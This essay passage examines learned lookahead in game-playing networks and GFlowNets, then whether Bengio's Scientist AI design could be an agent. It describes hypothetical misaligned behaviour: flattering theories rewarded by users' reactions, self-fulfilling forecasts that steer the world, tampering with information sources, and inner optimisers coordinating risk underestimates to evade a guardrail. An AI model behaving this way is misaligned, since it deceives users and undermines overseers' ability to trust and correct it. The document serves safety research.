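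The network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one move to the next. This state has the same 8 × 8 layout as the board, with 32 activations per square in each of three layers. The layers run three times before every move. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

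They first trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square, or that it never would. They scored the probes with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect predictions. In the second layer, probes that read a single square's activations scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the four directions, while probes that read one square of the raw board scored at most 0.31. Because one square of the board contains very little information, 3 × 3 patches give a fairer comparison. With these, the probes scored about 0.93 on the network and 0.41 on the raw board. Similar probes predicted the agent's own movements somewhat less accurately.

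The next experiment tested whether the agent acts on these plans. The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either kind of route. By default, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then used the probes' learned vectors to write a different plan into the activations, marking the short route as "never" and pointing the agent or the box toward the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so with random vectors of similar size.

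| Layer changed | Walking: learned vectors | Walking: random | Pushing: learned vectors | Pushing: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely between runs, but the learned vectors did better on average in every layer. The decoded plans therefore influence what the agent does, although this doesn't show how the agent makes them.

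When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to five moves, its decoded plans became more accurate, a clue that it may use the extra computation to search. They also built levels with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. With corridors of length 2, 6, 10 and 14, the agent needed to wait 0, 1, 2 and 3 moves, respectively, to solve at least half the levels. A signal can cross at least one square per layer, and each move involves nine rounds of layer computation, so the time a signal takes to cross the corridor explains little of this delay. In such levels, writing part of the missing plan into the activations could replace the waiting.

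In selected examples, the decoded plans grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several plans at once, which resembles bidirectional search. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to avoid it in all five examples. When removing a wall opened a better route, the plan changed in only three of five.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They found "path channels", sets of activations that each represent movement in one direction from every square. Some weights extend a path by one square at a time, forward or backward. Obstacles produce negative activations that travel back along a path and erase it, and when two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. Wiping the memory of all 59 path channels at each move cut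 the solve rate by 57.6%. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, while wiping the 37 non-path channels cut it by 10.5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compare path activations to action values, because the activations carry positive and negative signals from targets and obstacles back to earlier squares. A value-like number inside a network can therefore be part of an ongoing search, so finding one in a GFlowNet would not show that the network was only reading a stored estimate.

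### What carries over to GFlowNets

The training method is no obstacle, since GFlowNet training with a fixed backward policy is also a form of reinforcement learning.

Memory is a bigger difference. The Sokoban agent can work on a plan over several moves, whereas a standard GFlowNet starts afresh from the current state at every step, so any search would have to fit into one forward pass. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a Sokoban network with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence. Its plans for moving the boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block.

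Chess provides stronger evidence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which has 15 layers and chooses a move in one pass. On 22,500 difficult puzzles, they replaced the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. The third move of the best line is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activations on the square where that move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

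However, Leela's policy network learns to match the number of visits that a tree search gave each move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). A GFlowNet trained on targets from a tree search would be a closer parallel to Leela than an ordinary GFlowNet.

The Sokoban agent also maximises reward, so it needs only one good route per box and can suppress the others. A GFlowNet has to account for the rewards of all continuations. If the toy network simulated only the best pair, ab, it would never start with c, which it should do 21% of the time. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network considers several lines of play and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. But an early molecular fragment can lead to far more objects than any network could simulate one by one, so an internal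 search would have to select a few or group similar ones.

Training probably favored planning strongly in the Sokoban agent because the agent could make irreversible errors. A GFlowNet can't undo its steps either, but most partial objects still lead to some reward, and other routes to the same object can make up for an error. Training should favor planning more strongly when value depends on combinations, as when b and c are worth little separately but 50 together.

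Board games also provide a convenient place to store a plan, because every future move lands on a square that is already in the input, but a network that reads a half-built molecule has no nodes for atoms not yet added.

### What probes of a GFlowNet have found

No published study appears to have tested a trained GFlowNet for internal search. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) comes closest. It examines SynFlowNet, a GFlowNet that assembles molecules from purchasable ingredients using known reactions, with a standard drug-likeness score as its reward. Using the network's activations for 32,054 molecules, the researchers trained probes to predict eleven chemical properties, and the probes did well on many of them.

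They then repeated the test on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Probes explained 58.6% of the variation in drug-likeness with the trained network and 58.1% with the untrained one. Training made little difference for the other properties either, so the probes mostly detected information that the architecture passes along from its input. As A S and colleagues note, the probes tested for properties of the current molecule, not for how the network chooses its next step. The trained weights no longer exist, so it is also impossible to change this network's activations and observe what it builds.

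*GFlowState* (2026) presents a tool for examining how a GFlowNet's routes and step probabilities change during training. The tool helps developers find neglected regions, but it does not examine how the network computes those probabilities.

### Four tests for a GFlowNet

The Sokoban and chess experiments suggest tests that could distinguish a summary from a simulation. For these tests, the network has to receive a description of the problem as input, so that changing the problem after training also changes the input.

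| Test | If the network uses a learned summary | If it simulates continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Decode particular later states | Probes find little beyond the total flow and what an untrained network also shows | Probes find separate later states and their rewards |
| Alter one of those states | The next step doesn't change in the matching way | The next step changes as if that state's reward had changed |
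| Add computation | Little or no gain | Smaller errors, especially when rewards are far away |
| Change a distant branch | Correct for familiar kinds of change, with no extra delay for distant ones | Correct for unfamiliar changes too, with a longer delay for more distant ones |

The toy network that reads the three factors is large enough for the first two tests. At the start, researchers would look for separate representations of ab, ac and bc. They would need an untrained network for comparison, because the reward of ab is just the product of two inputs. Failing to find these representations would not be conclusive either, since the researchers might be looking for the wrong thing. The Sokoban agent, for example, stores plans by square, and probes for "the action in five moves' time" did only slightly better than probes of the raw board.

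Randomness makes decoding harder in a GFlowNet. The trained Sokoban agent always takes its top-ranked action, so Bush and colleagues could label each square with what happened later. The toy builder can make any of the three pairs, and even the best guess at the start would be right only 57% of the time. Probes should therefore predict the probabilities or rewards of later states rather than the one outcome that followed.

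Altering a later state gives a more precise test. Suppose researchers find the activations that represent ab and change them to represent a reward of zero. If the network computes flows from the pairs, the flows of a and b should fall from 6 and 5 to 2 and 1, while the flow of c stays at 3. The builder would then start with c 50% of the time instead of 21%, even though the researchers didn't change anything that represents c. If the network uses the shortcut, a probe for ab would probably pick up the factors of a and b themselves. Reducing those factors would also lower the flow of c, because the shortcut multiplies c's factor by half their sum.

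The other two tests need longer constructions. For example, a builder might follow a branching map without loops, using a network that sees the whole map. The left branch leads to rewards totalling 8 and the right branch to rewards totalling 4, so the builder should go left 67% of the time. If a wall deep in the left branch then cuts off rewards worth 6, the correct probability of going left falls to 2/6, or 33%. A network that has learned to add up the rewards on each side, without checking whether a route reaches them, would stay at 67%.

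Researchers could place the wall 2, 6, 10 or 14 steps away, as in the corridor experiment, and measure how much computation the network needs before its first choice changes. A recurrent GFlowNet could run extra rounds before choosing. An ordinary one can't, but researchers could read a provisional choice from each layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela. They would also have to check for delays caused only by the architecture, because many graph networks pass information along one link per layer. To do this, they could find the first layer at which a probe near the start can detect the wall. If the choice changes much later than that, the time information takes to reach the start doesn't fully explain the delay.

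A network could pass all four tests and still not follow its simulation closely. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of lookahead, and the later moves of the winning line still affected its output. However, the last layers favoured safer play, and steering the network away from this bias recovered the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. A GFlowNet could likewise simulate continuations correctly, but a learned bias towards common fragments could outweigh the result. Tests should therefore measure the size of the change after an alteration as well as its direction. If erasing ab raised the chance of starting with c only from 21% to 25%, the first choice would depend mostly on something other than the simulation.

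## Whether lookahead over hypotheses makes a Scientist AI an agent

A GFlowNet looks ahead to the finished objects it builds, whether they are molecules or scientific theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using GFlowNets that build theories in a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. If a GFlowNet already plans toward outcomes, that description looks doubtful.

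### A generator of theories

The 2025 design combines a world model, which generates causal theories to explain a set of observations, with an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. Suppose one theory has a 60% probability and implies that a drug's risk is 1%, while another has a 40% probability and implies that the risk is 30%. The weighted average is 12.6%, whereas a system that used only the more likely theory would answer 1%.

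Each theory's weight is its posterior probability, which is proportional to prior times likelihood, as in the earlier causal-graph example. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory, so a theory that is ten bits longer than another must make the data 1,024 times more likely to have the same weight.

Bengio and colleagues propose GFlowNet methods for sampling theories, training the inference machine, finding short explanations while answering a question, and choosing informative experiments. But they present GFlowNets as one option in a family of methods that also includes diffusion models. They acknowledge that such methods have so far produced only short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

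Their argument that the system is not an agent uses three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. For example, a chess program prefers winning. A classifier trained only to match its data has no preference, but it would have one if its training counted errors on one class double. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep the three pillars and aim to limit affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence.

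### The Predictor and the Explainer

GFlowNets almost disappear from the version of the Scientist AI that LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, published in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds the design around a Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training data separate established facts from people's claims. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website made the claim, and the Predictor has to infer why.

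A second network, the Explainer, suggests statements that might be relevant to a question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each suggestion is to be true and averages over the possibilities. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a learned amortised proposal model.

The paper doesn't specify a GFlowNet objective for either network. It allows any Predictor loss that reaches zero only at the correct Bayesian probabilities, and it leaves the Explainer's loss open. GFlowNet research appears only in citations, including one to early work on sampling causal graphs.

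Flows are still relevant. If the Explainer writes statements word by word and samples them in proportion to some score, the probabilities of its early words must depend on the scores of the statements those words can lead to, whatever loss was used to train it.

The Explainer has less power than the 2025 theory generator because the Predictor evaluates its suggestions. It could still influence an answer if the Predictor's probabilities are inconsistent. For example, the Predictor might put the risk of an action at 10% when it averages over one set of suggestions and at 3% when it averages over another. An Explainer that favours the second set would make the action look safer, even if none of its suggestions were false. What the Explainer's training rewards therefore matters.

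### The case that it is already an agent

A theory generator is a policy that chooses one step at a time. The logarithm of its flow is a soft value function, and when the backward policy is fixed, training the generator is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues blame reinforcement learning for much of the danger in current AI. The generator avoids early steps that lead to bad theories for the same reason a game player avoids moves that lead to losing positions. It might also learn to search internally, as some game-playing networks appear to do.

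The difference between sampling and maximising offers limited reassurance, since raising the reward to a high enough power turns sampling into maximising. A critic could conclude that the generator already has the goal of reaching high-scoring theories and can plan toward it. On this view, it lacks only a way to act on the world, which its users provide when they act on its answers. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues accepted that even a system that only answers questions affects the world through its users.

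The reply is that the generator only navigates a graph of unfinished theories. Completing a theory changes nothing outside the computer, and the observations fixed the theory's score before the generator began. A reinforcement learning agent in a laboratory might earn more reward by tampering with the instruments, but the theory generator can reduce its loss only by changing its own parameters until its probabilities match the posterior. There is only one correct posterior, so the generator has no room for preferences. Nothing that happens after it gives an answer affects its training. LawZero similarly describes the Predictor as having no incentive to influence what follows from its predictions.

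### Two rewards with the same flows

The three-item toy case can test both arguments. Let a, b and c be causal mechanisms, and let a theory combine two of them. The theories are equally long, and their fit to the data gives ab a reward of 8, ac a reward of 4 and bc a reward of 2. The generator should produce bc 14% of the time.

Now suppose a new observation has probability 2% under ab, 2% under ac and 50% under bc. Multiplying the old rewards by these likelihoods gives new rewards in the ratio 8:4:50, the same as in the earlier test of stored policies. Retraining with the uniform backward policy gives the flows in the table below.

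Suppose instead there is no new observation, but the developers multiply each theory's reward by how warmly users respond to it. Users respond 25 times as warmly to bc as to the other theories, perhaps because it flatters them. The rewards are again in the ratio 8:4:50.

| | New observation | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of ab, ac and bc | 8 : 4 : 50 | 8 : 4 : 50 |
| Flows of a, b and c | 6 : 29 : 27 | 6 : 29 : 27 |
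| How often the generator produces bc | 81% | 81% |
| Probability of bc given the evidence | 81% | 14% |
| Would different reactions change the training? | No | Yes |

The two generators have the same policy and the same soft values, up to a constant. They could also have identical weights, in which case no probe of the network could tell them apart, even though one reports the evidence and the other tells people what they like to hear. We therefore can't tell from the flow mathematics whether a theory generator pursues outcomes in the world unless we also know where its reward came from.

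The difference grows when theories can change their readers. If a theory makes people anxious, and anxious people come back and respond more, a reward based on their responses favours that theory for its effect on them. The generator then looks ahead past the finished theory to its effects on readers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes the same criticism of current assistants, arguing that training them to please amounts to training them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs.

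Storing the reactions in a fixed file would not solve this, because the reward would still favour theories for their effect on people. The same file is harmless if it serves as evidence instead of setting the reward. A good theory of users should explain why a user praised bc, but a fondness for flattery explains that without making bc more likely to be true.

The experiment generator in the 2025 proposal falls between the two cases. Its reward is the information that an experiment is likely to provide, so it looks ahead to events in a real laboratory. The reply that the outcomes are only hypotheses is therefore much weaker here. An experiment could score well and still be dangerous, so Bengio and colleagues want a separate safety check on the generator's suggestions. They also warn that the system might tamper with its sources of information, and propose excluding such tampering from the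 experiments it may consider. A Scientist AI may need experiments more than its designers would like, because observations alone often can't show which of two correlated things causes the other.

### When an accurate answer changes the world

Even a reward for accuracy can depend on a forecast's consequences. Suppose that publishing a 10% chance that a bank will fail leaves the chance at 10%, while publishing 99% starts a panic that raises it to 99%. Either forecast is correct once published, but the outcome is easier to predict after the panic, so the average logarithmic loss is 0.06 instead of 0.33. If a system were trained to minimise its loss after publication, training would favour the forecast that starts the panic.

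*Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls a system "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing which prediction to make. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project (Bengio, 2025), applies this condition to anticipated effects as well as real ones. A system that never interacts with the world during training could still model how engineers would react to a biased forecast, so training must not reward it for lower errors in that imagined future either.

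One remedy in the 2025 proposal is to ask about a world in which the system's answer has no effect. Critics object that the answers then describe the wrong world, since people will act on them. The 2026 design meets this objection by treating each released answer as an intervention and having the Predictor estimate its effects. In the bank example, it would find that forecasts of 10% and 99% are both self-consistent. Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, then chooses between them using explicit criteria that people can inspect, such as lower risk of harm.

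The complete system therefore chooses answers for their consequences, but it does this in readable code, not in the Predictor's weights. Developers can also use a scaffold to build an agent, for example by repeatedly asking what action would achieve a goal and then carrying it out. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a system may be an agent even if its Predictor is not.

### What consequence-invariance rules out

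The 2026 paper states the rule about consequences as a mathematical condition. It concerns rearrangements of future events that leave the past unchanged and preserve the events' prior probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such rearrangement, each possible update to a Predictor is as likely as the corresponding update to its rearranged counterpart. Bengio and colleagues proved that the exact posterior satisfies a similar condition, because the data that determine it all lie in the past.

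In their example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor's forecast influences the direction, and any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. A Predictor could push the number toward +5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number is below 5, and 25% whenever it is above. Another Predictor could push it toward −5 in the same way. A training process that rewards high numbers would favour the Predictor that pushes toward +5, so that process fails the condition.

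The paper acknowledges that the symmetry offers no protection against a Predictor that steers toward zero, because such a Predictor is its own mirror image. Training can also treat two steering Predictors alike without discouraging either. If there are 1,000 interchangeable targets and the initial network favours none of them, any particular target can emerge in at most one training run in 1,000, but every run could still produce a Predictor that steers toward *some* target. Consequence-invariance removes a reason for training to create goals, but showing that goals won't appear anyway requires a further argument.

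### Goals that training did not ask for

An inner optimiser is a process that forms inside a network during training and pursues an objective of its own. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* includes a disagreement about whether one could form in a predictor trained on fixed data. One contributor argues that a sufficiently capable system could work out how to influence the world at the first attempt, with no practice in training. Another replies that nobody has shown why such a system would try to.

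Bengio answers that dangerous predictors are extremely rare. In his talk, he used Go as an example. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Steering the world against human resistance should be at least as hard, so training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor by accident.

The 2026 paper develops this into a theorem. The designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's own estimate, would make the event too much more likely. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers still raise the log odds of the event by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers. To do this, it would usually have to underestimate the risk many times in a coordinated way.

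The proof sorts Predictors into bands with similar losses and uses two quantities. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are newly initialised, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The dangerous share is at most C × R in each band, so it is at most C × R overall. The hard part is showing that C × R is small.

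To suggest how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. For all this harm to occur, the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10^−20,000. They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

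### How much the rarity argument can bear

The probability of all 10,000 errors depends heavily on whether they are independent, and an inner optimiser would make them dependent. A single rule, such as "underrate any risk that comes from this chatbot", could cause all of them at once. A probability of 10^−20,000 corresponds to about 66,000 bits of information, and a rule like this can be specified in far fewer.

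Suppose that, within some band, one in a million newly initialised Predictors contains such a rule. Then R is at least one in a million. If training multiplies that share by 10,000, the bound on the probability of a dangerous Predictor is no better than 1%. Nobody knows the real numbers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and that they haven't shown that R is small for any specific scenario.

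In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments of this general type to the creationist argument that very few possible proteins work, so nature could not have found the ones that work at random. Neither evolution nor training searches at random. The 2026 paper allows for this through C. It also has a fair answer to the comparison, which is that natural selection rewards proteins that work, whereas consequence-invariant training doesn't reward harm.

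But training might reward most of what an inner optimiser needs. Predicting people and companies well requires some model of how they plan, so rewarding accuracy alone could lead a network to develop general planning machinery. The network would then still have to apply that machinery to an aim of its own. It is unclear whether training would ever lead to that step, but it looks much smaller than making 10,000 separate mistakes. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer and so less probable, and that limited computing power leaves little to spare for plotting. The length argument applies to theories in the posterior, and it carries over to a network's weights only if training similarly favours simplicity.

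The loss wouldn't reveal the problem either. The 2026 design requires training to give questions about safety a minimum weight. Suppose that weight is 1%, the dangerous errors affect one safety question in a million, and each error adds 10 to the loss on its question. The average loss then rises by only 0.0000001. A dangerous Predictor could therefore fall in the same band as an almost perfect one, which is why R and C matter so much.

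Bengio and colleagues also argue that an inner optimiser working through the Explainer's written statements would leave a trace that people could inspect. They say one that bypassed the statements would have to make the Predictor's answers deviate from the posterior, which the loss penalises. They concede that a network may hold knowledge that never appears in words. The theorem also does not cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors, and it assumes that the data and the prior are not rigged.

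Readers who reject the rarity argument can still rely on a weaker result. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior. The system is then safe if the posterior predicts the relevant dangers well enough for the guardrail to work. The result does not establish how much computing power is enough.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, says other critics doubt that the approach would be so sound in practice, or expect it to arrive too late because leading AI systems are advancing so fast. Bengio has become more confident that a technical solution is possible within a reasonable number of years, but he acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that this view is uncommon among researchers who focus on catastrophic risks.

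Experiments could partly test the rarity argument. Researchers could train many small Predictors, group them by loss and search each group for coordinated underestimates of harm. They could also check whether features that guide training, such as the size of its updates, predict which networks are dangerous. If these features do, C could be large. Finding many dangerous Predictors within a narrow band of loss would refute the claim that R is small for that kind of harm. The claim could still be false if the search found none, because it might have missed them.
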